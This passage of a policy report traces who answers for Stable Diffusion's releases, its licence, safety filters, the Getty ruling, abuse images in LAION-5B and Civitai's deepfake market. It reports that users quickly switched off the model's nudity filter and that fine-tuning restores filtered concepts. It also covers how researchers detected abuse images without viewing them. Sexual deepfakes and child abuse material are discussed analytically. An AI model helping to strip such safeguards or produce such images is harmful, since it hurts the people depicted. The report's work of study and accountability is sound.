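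Much of this disagreement arises because people use "made" or "released" for several different acts. The universities and Runway did most of the design, Stability paid for the training and publicised the result, and CompVis posted the files. Each account is defensible for the act its writers had in mind. But Kamachee and colleagues are concerned with people who altered downloaded weights, and the download that August came from CompVis's pages. Anyone who relied on their account to complain about the posting of the files, the one act that nobody could undo, would write to the wrong organisation.

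Two weeks before the public release, Apolinário Passos of Hugging Face suggested in a group chat that the academic model should have a different name from Stability's service, but the partners kept the single name. Passos worried that someone might take the open model without its safeguards, generate "horrible things" and present them as the work of Stable Diffusion. Stability would then find it hard to explain that its own service had filters.

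Munn and colleagues argued that openness let Stability distance itself from what people did with the model. The chat complicates this, because the shared name led the public to associate Stability with the download whether or not it had posted the files. The message is also relevant to whether the makers could foresee misuse, since it describes the general kind of misuse that followed.

### The dispute over version 1.5

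In October 2022 Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its own Hugging Face page, and Stability asked Hugging Face to take it down. julien-c, the Hugging Face employee who handled the request, wrote in *🚩 Report : Legal issue(s)* that Stability had called the file a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face was still waiting for a formal legal request and did not know what, if anything, the two companies had agreed. It marked the page as having disputed rights, reserved the option of disabling it, and asked both companies to explain themselves publicly.

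Runway's chief executive replied that version 1.5 continued latent diffusion work that Runway had helped to create and publish, and named Esser and Rombach as the developers of Stable Diffusion. The chief executive denied any breach of intellectual property and thanked Stability, which had claimed to own the model, for a "compute donation". Stability's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the discussion with a notice that gives no reason for the withdrawal.

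The licence on versions 1.1 to 1.4 did not settle whether Runway could release version 1.5 without permission, though several people in the thread thought it did. It was a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence to copy the model and distribute altered versions, and they reasoned that it covered version 1.5 because that was a further stage of the same training. The licence allowed people to share what they made from the published weights, but it did not establish who had the right to publish new weights trained on Stability's computers. Any private agreement between the companies would have been better evidence of that right.

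In practice, anyone with a copy of the file and an account to upload it from could release the model, and Runway had both. Stability could object only by asking the host to act, and the host could remove the page but had no way to tell which company was right. Other commenters believed that Stability, under pressure from a member of the US Congress, had been holding back version 1.5 until it could make sexual imagery harder to produce. If they were right, Stability wanted to delay the release on safety grounds but could not, even though it had paid for the model, because Runway disagreed.

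One commenter replied that a delay would have been pointless, since version 1.4 was already public and could do much the same. That is a fair point about what was possible in October 2022, but the commenter underrated how much a release affects what people go on to use. People were still downloading version 1.5 in large numbers years later.

Accounts of its origin vary as much as those of the earlier versions. Smith called it an unofficial release. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), published after the original page had disappeared, reported that Runway created it with funding from Stability. Suppose the adapter made from the woman's photographs was for version 1.5. Both companies could give her accurate but incomplete answers. Runway could say that it only continued a model others had paid for and published, and Stability could say that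 it had tried to have the file removed.

### A licence that nobody enforced

The makers tried to pass some responsibility on to users. CompVis released the 1.x versions under the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, where RAIL stands for responsible AI licence. It allowed people to use, change and sell the model but prohibited certain uses. Anyone who shared a copy or an altered version had to impose the same restrictions on the next person, so in principle the licence covered both the hobbyist who trained the adapter and the stranger who used it.

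Yet no developer of a generative model had gone to court for damages or an injunction over terms like these, according to Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. At most, developers had suspended some accounts, which has no effect on a person who runs a downloaded model at home. Henderson and Lemley treat image models such as Stable Diffusion as a perfect test case, because almost all the licences include terms that would rule out non-consensual intimate images and plenty of people had used the models to make them. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the operators of websites that misused open models, but as a public authority using a California statute.

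Henderson and Lemley attribute this to the risk that the developers would lose, rather than to the cost of lawsuits, since some of the companies are among the largest in the world. A licence permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid, but copyright may not cover a model's weights, because a court could regard them as purely functional. Nobody would then need permission to copy them. A developer could argue that the user had broken a contract, but some American courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law leaves free. A contract also binds only people who agreed to it, and someone who gets a merged model file from a stranger may never have seen the terms.

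The licence's wording is another difficulty. Henderson and Lemley quote clauses from the version 2 licence that prohibit using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", to exploit vulnerable groups, or to spread false information in order to harm someone. They reasonably read the licence as covering intimate images, but none of the clauses they quote mentions sexual images, and someone who made such images and showed them to nobody could deny having harassed anyone.

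It is also unclear who would have brought the case. The copyright line in the version 1.x licence named "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors", but not Stability or Runway. The right to enforce the restrictions therefore seems to have belonged to two researchers and a group of unnamed contributors, though their employers might also have had a claim to the copyright. Stability did put its name on the licence for version 2.0.

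Some lawyers have proposed stronger terms. In *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*, Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024) point out that developers who use ordinary open-source licences cannot withdraw permission later. They cite Microsoft, which deleted a language model from Hugging Face because it had not been tested for toxicity. People had already downloaded and reshared the model, and their licence remained valid. Gagnon and colleagues would let a developer add restrictions, require everyone to move to a newer version, or revoke the licence. The developer would have to act in good faith, treat all users alike and allow time to comply, and everyone who had shared the model would have to forward the notice of the change.

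This would have given the makers of Stable Diffusion a clearer legal position once they learned about misuse, but it would probably have changed little for people who were already ignoring the licence. Gagnon and colleagues concede that the licence text alone is unlikely to ensure that a change reaches everyone downstream, and Henderson and Lemley's doubts about copyright in weights would also apply to the scheme. It would work best against companies and hosts, who have reasons to obey a notice even if they doubt that a court would enforce it.

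Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to ban. They point out that private restrictions also discourage honest research and protect developers from competition. They think a government should not count such terms as a safeguard before any court has tested them.

### The safety filter and the training data

The download also came with a filter, a separate program that examined each finished picture and blocked those it classified as sexual. Users could choose whether to keep it. Two months after the release, one participant in the thread about version 1.5 wrote that people had worked out how to switch it off "in no time". That is one anonymous remark, but Passos's message shows that at least one person preparing the launch expected the same thing.

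CompVis's documentation described the weights as research artefacts and advised against using them in products or services without additional safety mechanisms, but the licence allowed commercial use. CompVis, which knew the model best, was therefore leaving the remaining safety work to whoever came next. Widder and Nafus observed the same pattern among other engineers and called it dislocated accountability. The documentation also stated that the training data contained adult material and that true representations of people were outside the model's intended use. Neither statement stopped anyone from using the model to depict real people, but both record what its makers knew at the time.

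Before training version 2.0, Stability filtered sexual images out of the training data so that the model would have fewer to learn from. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes Mostaque's reason: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." NSFW ("not safe for work") means sexual or otherwise explicit material. He thought a developer had to remove one or the other to prevent the model from combining them. Some users objected, and version 2.1 followed in December with adjusted filter settings.

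Evidence from the Getty trial suggests that such filters miss some pictures. From version 1.2 onwards, the makers tried to exclude pictures with watermarks, the faint logos that agencies print across their photographs, by dropping any picture that a program rated more than 50% likely to have one. The model still produced watermarks, and the experts for both sides agreed that even the best filter would leave some watermarked pictures in the data. Stability set a much stricter threshold for sexual content in version 2.0, 0.1 on the detector's scale, so that filter may have caught more. But filtering the original data doesn't prevent a fine-tuner from training the model on sexual pictures afterwards.

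One advantage of filtering over a licence is that nobody has to enforce it. Outsiders can also examine the developer's filtering decisions, as long as the developer records them. Stability recorded less over time. The documentation for versions 1 and 2 described the training data and admitted that it contained adult material, but by the XL models of 2023 the company no longer explained how it had trained them and did not mention adult or violent content. Although the later models were clearly Stability's own, outsiders had less documentation to use in holding the company accountable.

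### How the High Court decided who answered for what

Getty sued only Stability. It accused the company of using millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion without permission, and of infringing its trade marks when the model reproduced Getty's watermarks. The judge, Smith, first had to decide which versions Stability was responsible for. Stability accepted that it had offered version 1.x through its API and version 1.4 through DreamStudio, but denied publishing the copies that people downloaded from CompVis's pages. Getty accepted that its claims over those copies would fail if Stability was right.

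The documents showed that Stability had been involved in developing the model, though Smith could not tell how deeply. The extent did not matter because Getty had expressly given up any argument that Stability was jointly liable with Rombach, CompVis or Runway. Without that argument, Smith held, paying for the computing was not enough to make Stability directly liable for infringement after the release, and neither would directing, commissioning or procuring the model's development have been.

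Under this rule, a company could commission an entire model and have no direct liability for its publication if someone else published it. But the rule covers only direct liability for infringing rights such as copyright and trade marks. Smith was not asked to decide whether Stability shared responsibility with its partners, so she did not rule it out.

The argument about the release depended heavily on Mostaque's wording. In June 2022 he asked an investment firm to support "our cutting edge open image model" and told Amazon that the CompVis team was now "part of team stability". Getty took this as proof that Stability controlled the product. Smith thought that people working together would naturally say "our" and "we". She also had a message from Christoph Schuhmann of LAION, who expected Stability to announce the model as a cooperative effort by four organisations. Nobody in the chat contradicted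 him.

She gave more weight to the web pages. CompVis controlled the accounts where the files appeared, and on its GitHub page it linked to Ommer's laboratory and thanked Stability for "a generous compute donation". The licence named two individuals as copyright owners. Stability's announcements linked to those pages, but she regarded the links as information about where to find the model. By contrast, when version 2.0 came out three months later, Stability referred people to "our GitHub", posted the weights under its own name on Hugging Face and appeared on the licence. She concluded that Stability had no direct liability for the release of version 1.x on CompVis's pages.

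Responsibility therefore varied with the route by which a user reached the model.

| Version and route | Who made it available | Did Stability answer for it in this case? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.4, downloaded from CompVis's pages | CompVis | No |
| 1.x through Stability's API | Stability | Yes, as it accepted |
| 1.4 on DreamStudio | Stability | Yes, as it accepted |
| 1.5, downloaded from Runway's page | Runway | Undecided, because Getty dropped this version |
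| 2.0, 2.1 and XL | Stability | Yes, as both sides agreed |
| 1.6, available online only | Stability | Yes, as both sides agreed |

The first row could easily have been different. In July 2022 Mostaque told colleagues that the model would go up on both the CompVis and the Stability GitHub pages, but the Stability page was not in place at release. If it had been, Stability would probably have had to answer for those downloads, even though its part in making the model would have been the same. Nothing in the judgment suggests that Stability arranged this to avoid liability, but another company could.

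The finding also rests on limited evidence, since hardly any witness evidence dealt with the release. A Stability employee named Vencu, who had provided computing services to the researchers and taken part in some of the chats, did not testify. Getty asked Smith to draw a conclusion against the company from his absence, but she refused because the documents supported the opposite conclusion. She accepted that he would have had relevant evidence to give about the model's development.

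### The other findings and the appeal

Getty had already dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that any of it took place in the United Kingdom. Its remaining copyright argument was that the finished model was an "infringing copy", which Stability had imported by letting people in Britain download it. Smith rejected this because the weights do not store or reproduce the photographs (Faegre Drinker, *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence*, 2025; New Law Journal, *NLJ this week*).

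Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim. Smith found limited, historic infringement where early versions had produced pictures with the watermark of iStock, a Getty company. Stability had argued that the user who generates a picture is responsible for what appears in it, but that defence must have failed for those pictures. Since Smith had already excluded the CompVis downloads, any finding about version 1.x covered only DreamStudio and the API. Stability could therefore be liable for a watermark that version 1.4 produced on its website, but not for the same watermark produced by the same weights on someone's home computer.

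Reading this as a precedent for intimate images would be unwise. Getty did not rely on any prompt that contained its trade marks, so the watermarks it complained of had appeared without the user asking for them, whereas a sexual picture of a particular woman appears because somebody asked for it. A company that ran the model as a service would then have a better case for blaming the user, although it would also have had a chance to refuse the request.

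The trial also showed how hard it is to trace a picture to the model that made it. Getty collected 26 pictures that members of the public had generated and that bore its main watermark, but it could identify the version of Stable Diffusion behind only six. Getty had to prove its case separately for each version. A person who finds a fake picture of herself online is likely to have fewer means of tracing it than Getty had.

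Getty and Stability both sought permission to appeal. In December 2025, Smith gave Getty permission on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she called a novel and important point of law, but refused Stability permission on trade marks (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, High Court of Justice, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. A win for Getty would probably affect only the later versions that Stability itself offered for download, because the claim over versions 1.1 to 1.4 failed because of the finding about who released them.

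### What remained in dispute

Tracing the funding and authorship of Stable Diffusion shows where its design came from, whose computers trained it, and whose account each version appeared on. A researcher using only Bommasani and colleagues' map would have missed Stability's payments, and one using only press reports would have missed CompVis's part in the release, but the two kinds of evidence together leave little doubt about either.

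Stability could have refused to lend its computers before the training began. Whether it had any right to stop CompVis from releasing the model in August, or Runway in October, depends on what the parties had agreed. It is also unsettled whether a company that pays for a model should share responsibility for what its partners publish, because Getty dropped the argument that would have raised the question.

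American claimants have been more inclined to sue several companies together. A group of artists is suing Stability, Runway, the image generator Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt. The car photography company Evox Productions has sued Stability, Runway and DeviantArt, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. Getty has a separate American case against Stability, which was continuing when Tobitt (2025) reported on the London judgment in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*. All three cases are about the use of pictures in training, so they will not decide who is accountable for sexual images, but the first two could show how a court divides responsibility between companies that worked on the same model. In the artists' case, the judge has moved the next major hearing to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes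 the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

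## LAION-5B: abuse images found in the training data

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion image URLs and captions that LAION compiled. Stable Diffusion's developers used it to find training images. In December 2023, a Stanford researcher reported that some of the URLs led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Outsiders could trace the problem from the dataset to the model only because LAION had published the list and the model's developers had said which parts of it they used.

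### What the list contains and who paid for it

To build the list, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and took the addresses of pictures that had a text description attached. Their software downloaded the pictures and used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits a picture, to discard pairs that did not match. This removed about 90% of the original 50 billion pairs.

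The team also used CLIP to look for illegal pictures and removed those it detected. The team kept other sexual pictures, which made up about 3% of the list, or some 175 million entries. Each entry came with a score for how likely the picture was to be sexual, so users could decide what to filter out.

The datasheet published with the paper, *Appendix (LAION-5B)*, warns that putting a model into production using the unfiltered list would be "neither safe nor responsible". It lists two sponsors, Hugging Face and Stability AI. Stability therefore helped to pay for a dataset whose makers advised against commercial use, then ran a commercial service on a model trained with it. The paper came out in October 2022, two months after Stable Diffusion, but the model's own documentation already contained a similar warning.

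A University of Washington office had decided that the project needed no ethics review, because the data were public and the team did not interact with the people in the pictures. The ethics reviewers for the conference that published the paper found no serious issues. Nothing in the datasheet suggests that either of these outside bodies looked for illegal pictures.

Stable Diffusion's makers filtered the list, but their documentation for the 1.x versions lists no filter for sexual content. According to that documentation, they began training on the English part, about 2.3 billion pairs. For version 1.2, they selected larger pictures that one program rated as attractive and another rated as unlikely to have a watermark. Version 1.5 continued from version 1.2 on a similar selection. LAION supplied the sexual-content score alongside the watermark score, so using it would have taken little extra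 work.

### How Stanford identified the images without looking at them

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel tried to measure how much abuse material the dataset contained. He was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studies the misuse of online technology. Most American institutions are not allowed to view such images, even to confirm what they are, so he had to identify them without looking at them.

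Thiel explained the procedure in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. He started with the pictures that LAION's program had rated most likely to be sexual and sent their URLs to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each picture, computes a fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who may lawfully view this material, then checked the matches. Thiel also searched the dataset for pictures similar to the confirmed ones and ran those through PhotoDNA.

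Two further checks looked for images that this missed. A classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, flagged possible abuse images that were not yet in any database, and the Canadian centre examined the most likely ones. Thiel also compared exact fingerprints in LAION's metadata with a list held by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports the counts for one segment of LAION-5B's non-English part. PhotoDNA first matched 27 pictures. A search for similar ones produced 2,773 candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. Of those, 88 also matched, representing 43 different pictures after duplicates were removed. Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries in the whole dataset, and outside parties confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery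 of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023).

LAION-5B probably linked to more abuse images than Thiel found. Checking the whole list at PhotoDNA's default limit of five requests a second would take 37 years, so he checked only the entries most likely to be abuse images. About 30% of the addresses he tried no longer worked. He told Hendrix that the dead links alone might add 30 to 50% to his count, and that his gut feeling was that the true total was two to five times what he had found.

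Nine months before the report, Bommasani and colleagues recorded LAION-5B as a dependency of Stable Diffusion in their map of AI assets and described the dataset as "filtered for problematic content". LAION had filtered it, but the map did not show that the filter had failed.

### What LAION and Hugging Face knew beforehand

LAION knew of the general risk. 404 Media reported that in 2021 a researcher asked on LAION's public chat server how it dealt with illegal material, and its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, replied that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". He is probably the Vencu whom the Getty judgment identifies as a Stability employee. If so, at least one person working for Stability also understood the risk.

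In August 2022 someone reported an entry to Hugging Face because its caption suggested child abuse. One of LAION-5B's engineers answered seven months later. By then the link was dead and the engineer had removed the entry because of its caption. Hugging Face had sponsored the dataset, hosted it and received the complaint, so it was better placed than most hosts to ask LAION for a proper check. Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, later wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and had found none. They may well have found none, because American law prevented most people from searching properly.

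Thiel thought LAION could have removed every abuse image already known to child-safety organisations if it had consulted one while building the dataset. LAION instead relied on its own keywords, including "underaged", a legal concept that an image model has not really learned. LAION's later clean-up supports Thiel on the technical point, because it worked by comparing image fingerprints with lists from such organisations. It is less certain that they would have given those lists to a group of volunteers in 2021.

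### Withdrawal and the cleaned dataset

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, a day before Stanford published its findings. LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of them from Bloomberg, although Stanford had known for weeks or even months. The complaint is reasonable, since the links stayed available in the meantime. Hendrix understood that a German state data protection commissioner had contacted LAION almost immediately, which would make the commissioner the first public authority to ask it for an explanation.

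Cleaning the list was harder than withdrawing it. Thiel had hoped to delete the entries for abuse images, but realised that anyone could then find them by comparing the old and new versions. LAION avoided this by deleting tens of millions of harmless entries along with them.

LAION released the result, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 with 5.5 billion entries. It had compared the fingerprints in its records with 16.2 million supplied by the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove abuse images from the web. Using these and a list from Thiel, it removed 2,236 matching entries, including the 1,008 confirmed ones, without opening any of them. It also removed links to pictures that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might reveal private information about children.

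LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands, but the figure covers only images that LAION's partners already knew about. LAION also estimates that more than half of the links were dead by 2024, but that is little evidence of what Stable Diffusion learned from in 2022. Nearly all the matches relied on fingerprints of the pictures, which LAION had computed by early 2023, so the pictures must have been available to download then or earlier.

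In the same announcement, LAION takes "full accountability" for the accuracy of its datasets, but in a legal notice at the end it denies responsibility for anything the links lead to. LAION explained its conduct in more detail than many companies would, but it chose which questions to answer. It could only urge people who held the old list to delete it or switch to the new one.

In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported finding abuse images in another dataset, NudeNet, which researchers use to train image classifiers. More than 250 academic works had cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it.

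### The model that stayed in circulation

Removing a picture from a dataset does not change models already trained on it. Thiel had therefore recommended that hosts stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without added safety measures, wherever feasible. Runway's page for version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. In its last month there, people downloaded the model more than 6 million times, according to IEEE Spectrum.

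Runway deleted the page on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released its cleaned list. The company called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher, had asked Runway days earlier why the model was still available, and IEEE Spectrum's contributors had asked Hugging Face similar questions. Hugging Face told them it had not removed the page. The timing suggests that the questions had an effect, but Runway did not say so, and its statement did not mention the abuse images.

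The file remained easy to get. Nair, posting on Hugging Face, told people whose software relied on Runway's page that they could use another copy. Other users posted mirrors and archives there, and at least one of these pointed to an exact duplicate. Civitai also kept the model and hundreds of its derivatives. It told IEEE Spectrum that it had no knowledge of the training data and would act only on evidence of misuse. Listed monthly downloads were still 1.5 million in spring 2026, a quarter of the figure before the removal. The deletion may explain little of the fall, because the model was by then more than three years old.

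Deleting this page also did not remove the earlier versions. Version 1.5 continued training from 1.2, which continued from 1.1, and according to the documentation, version 1.1 was trained on the broad English part of the list. Any abuse images used at that stage affected all the 1.x versions, including those on CompVis's pages.

### Whether the abuse images made the model capable of producing more

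Including the pictures in the dataset caused harm regardless of what the model later produced. Anyone who downloaded the full set for training very probably received illegal images, and the children in them had to contend with images of their abuse being used again. Dan Sexton of the Internet Watch Foundation told 404 Media that keeping such a picture off any part of the internet, including datasets, matters enormously to the child in it. Responsibility for this harm does not depend on showing that anyone misused Stable Diffusion. LAION distributed the links, and whoever downloaded the pictures for training copied them without an adequate check.

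Contributors to IEEE Spectrum make the stronger claim that models can produce abuse images because they trained on real ones, and that every model trained on LAION-5B learned from CSAM. Stability defended itself at the time by saying that Runway had released Stable Diffusion 1.5 and that Stability's own models used a "filtered subset" of the data. The documented filters for the 1.x versions selected images by size, appearance and watermarks, so they would have caught abuse images only by accident.

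Stable Diffusion very probably trained on some of the pictures, but it is unclear how many. LAION found 788 of the entries on Thiel's list in the English part of the dataset. According to the documentation, the model trained on that part for 237,000 steps, with 2,048 pictures per step. That comes to about 485 million pictures, or roughly a fifth of that part. If the developers drew pictures at random and every link worked, about 165 of the 788 would have been among them. Later training stages used narrower selections and could have added more.

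Any abuse images a model trained on would have been mixed with far more ordinary pornography. Sexual pictures outnumbered the 2,236 suspected abuse images in LAION-5B by nearly 80,000 to one. This small share does not prove a small effect, since DreamBooth can teach a model a face from three to five pictures. However, DreamBooth trains on those same pictures repeatedly.

Thiel was more cautious than much of the coverage. He wrote that the abuse images do not necessarily influence a model's output drastically, beyond the model's ability to combine the concepts of sexual activity and children, though they probably have some influence. In the interview, he attributed the capability to several factors, including the decision to train on both explicit images of adults and images of children. Kamachee and colleagues likewise attribute most of the misuse to a few models trained on pornographic web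 data and released with open weights and too few safeguards.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) supports the same conclusion with experimental evidence. The researchers filtered pictures of children out of a training set and tested whether the resulting model could still draw a child wearing glasses, a harmless stand-in for the illegal combination. When a small percentage of the children's pictures remained, the model needed only a few more attempts than an unfiltered one. Even after perfect filtering, someone could restore the missing concept by fine-tuning. The paper concludes that such filtering gives open-weight models no protection.

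Removing a couple of thousand abuse images is a much smaller change than removing nearly all images of children, so it would probably have done even less to limit what the model could combine. An obvious weakness of the experiment is that glasses are far more common than sexual abuse. A better test would compare two otherwise identical models, one trained with the abuse images and one without, but whoever ran it would have to possess the images.

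The evidence that abuse images in the training data influence a model's output is stronger for particular children. Thiel found that some pictures appeared up to eight times, and models tend to reproduce images they have trained on repeatedly. According to Stable Diffusion's documentation, its makers did not remove duplicates, and the model partly memorised some duplicated pictures. New images might therefore show the likeness of a victim whose picture recurred in the data. Offenders can also do this deliberately by fine-tuning a model on existing abuse images of one child, and IEEE Spectrum reports that some have done so. In those cases the fine-tuner supplies the likeness, whatever LAION's list contained.

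Responsibility for the model's general capability therefore lies less in LAION's failed filter than in the makers' decisions to train on sexual pictures that LAION had already scored for them and to release the weights. Google faced a similar choice with the first version of its image model Imagen, which it trained partly on LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. Imagen's developers found pornography and racist slurs in that dataset, and Google says it never released the model.

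Google's decision also shows why the discovery of the abuse images does little to help the woman whose photographs were used to train an adapter. Nothing connects those images to the fake pictures of her. The base model could generate a naked adult because it had trained on pictures of naked adults, some of which were probably private. Thiel told Hendrix that the dataset also contained a lot of non-consensual intimate imagery, including nude selfies that the people in them had most likely never wanted distributed.

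## Civitai: a marketplace for fine-tuned models and the companies that sustained it

An adapter that reproduces a woman's face reaches strangers only if somebody hosts it where they will look. From late 2022, the most likely place was Civitai, an American website where people share image models, adapters and the pictures they make with them. By November 2024, it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026).

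### How the marketplace works

Uploaders give each model a name, description, tags and sample pictures. Visitors can search by tag or sort by popularity, and most of the files are free. *CivitAI*, an entry in CTPwiki at Aarhus University, compares the site to DeviantArt, where artists display their portfolios, and notes that many members also upload detailed tutorials.

People without a suitable graphics card can generate pictures and train adapters on the site. They pay in Buzz, a currency that Civitai sells at 1,000 to the dollar. Members can tip each other in Buzz, creators earn it when others generate pictures with their models, and members of the creator programme can turn their earnings into cash. Civitai therefore hosts files for download and also operates a generation and training service.

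In October 2023 Civitai added bounties, which are paid requests. A member describes what they want, uploads example pictures and offers Buzz. Others submit entries, and the member rewards one or more of them. At the launch, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at least one bounty for a private person with no significant public presence online. So the hobbyist who trained the adapter of the woman may not have chosen her. Someone who knew her could have supplied the photographs and paid a stranger a few dollars to train the adapter.

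About 62% of the bounties that Ghosh and colleagues collected were for a LoRA adapter, and 30% were for finished pictures. This matters for the person depicted because the member who pays for an adapter can use it to make pictures of her long afterward, and so can other people.

### How three studies counted models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues counted every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" as a deepfake model, because an initial check suggested that nearly all of these models were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. At the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, with 14.9 million downloads in total.

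The tag is imperfect because uploaders can misapply it or leave it off, and someone uploading a model of a private person has good reason to leave it off. Even so, more than 1,000 of the tagged models also had an Instagram tag, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The finding that 96% of deepfake models target women comes from a different, smaller set. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models whose names included Stable Diffusion or Flux, a family of models that Black Forest Labs first released in August 2024. They excluded models with very few downloads and classified the remaining 15,349 by hand, using names and descriptions. Just over 2,080 were meant to depict real people, about 1,880 of them on Civitai. The researchers judged each subject's gender from the name.

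New uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in the month Flux came out. By December, 44% of the Flux adapters in the hand-labelled Civitai sample depicted real people. The timing suggests that a better base model increased the supply, although Civitai was also growing.

These counts don't show how many of the models people used to make sexual images. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves. Of the 34,439 tagged models, 4,998 had the tag "sexy" but only 77 had "nude". In the hand-labelled set, 257 models met the criteria for both a real person and sexual content, mostly because the person worked in adult entertainment. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that uploaders concealed the purpose of other models to stay within the site's rules. They may be right, but people can also make sexual images with a face adapter whose label doesn't suggest that use. During the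 study, Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which develops closed image models. This is relevant to the study's recommendations for open models but has little bearing on the counts.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) analyses a much larger Civitai collection of over 40 million images and 230,000 models. It counts models "intended to mimic real individuals", so it too classifies a file by its apparent purpose. It describes the number of such models as significant and reports a disproportionate rise in sexual and other explicit content. If the two collections are comparable, the "Celebrity" models would make up about 15% of the catalogue. The 40 million images include only those that users made public on the site, where rules prohibited sexual pictures of real people. They exclude pictures that people generated at home and posted elsewhere, which are the most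 likely to be non-consensual.

Ghosh and colleagues studied demand instead, using the 4,847 public bounties from 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025 for which they had complete data. They counted a bounty as a deepfake request if it asked for images of a real person, whether sexual or not. For bounties without explicit example pictures, they gave the language model GPT-4.1 the title, description and pictures. It flagged 315 possible requests, of which a human annotator rejected 16. For bounties with explicit pictures, they gave it only the text, because such models refuse to process very explicit pictures. It flagged another 31, of which the annotator rejected seven.

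This left 323 requests, or 6.7% of all bounties, and 289 of them targeted women. Actors were by far the largest group. The count is probably low, because the annotator reviewed only requests that GPT-4.1 had flagged, and the model could have missed explicit bounties that identified the person only in a picture. Ghosh and colleagues used a single annotator to limit exposure to disturbing material. On a test sample of 150 bounties, GPT-4.1's theme labels agreed fairly well with the annotator's, scoring 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

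Only 24 of the 323 requests counted as explicit based on their wording and example pictures, but a member who wants an adapter of an actress doesn't have to say what it is for.

### The companies behind the site

Civitai needed money and computing power to store large files and generate images for its members. Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a $5.1 million investment in 2023. The company grew from four people to fifteen in its first year, according to AIPressRoom's *Civitai founder champions open source, downplays AI deepfake porn*. The Aarhus wiki argues that the company turned its members' "labour of love" into capital. Andreessen Horowitz could have made its investment conditional on a rule about depicting real people, but only the investment contracts would show whether it asked for one.

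At first Civitai sent its users' prompts to OctoML, a company that generated the pictures on Amazon's servers. After an investigation by 404 Media, OctoML introduced a filter for sexual content. A message on the chat service Discord warned members that the filter was "very conservative" and would probably block harmless pictures as well. OctoML's filter changed what everyone could generate on the site, but it had no effect on people who downloaded models and ran them elsewhere.

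*Customization under Fire* (2026) quotes a case study from Runpod, another cloud supplier, that puts Civitai's on-site training at 868,069 adapters a month. A supplier's case study is advertising, so the number needs some caution. If it is roughly right, most of these adapters never appeared in the public catalogue, since Wagner and Cetinic's whole collection was about a quarter the size of one month's output. Outside researchers could not have counted the private adapters, but Civitai could have checked them because its members trained them through its own service.

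Model developers could also put pressure on the site. In July 2025 Stability AI prohibited the use of its models for sexually explicit content. Civitai announced in its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would remove Stability's core models from its generator to comply. Henderson and Lemley had found no developer that had sued a user over such terms. Stability got this result without suing because Civitai was a registered company that wanted to keep offering Stability's models.

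*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps the technologies behind AI-made intimate images. It includes cloud companies, domain name services and sign-in services among the suppliers that keep the sites behind these images running. It treats payment firms separately, as the companies that let people make money from the images. Payment firms had by far the greatest effect in Civitai's case.

### How payment firms brought about the ban

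Civitai tightened its rules on depicting real people in stages. It always prohibited sexual images of real people, but until May 2025 it allowed models that could make such images.

| Date | Rule on real people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2024 | Members may share models of real people but not sexual or suggestive pictures of them | People download the models and make the pictures elsewhere |
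| August 2024 | No bounties for real people | Such bounties continue to appear |
| Spring 2025 | Content showing real people earns no money and is harder to find | A complete ban replaces the rule within weeks |
| 22 May 2025 | No models or pictures of real people | Many models disappear within days, though users have saved copies of others |

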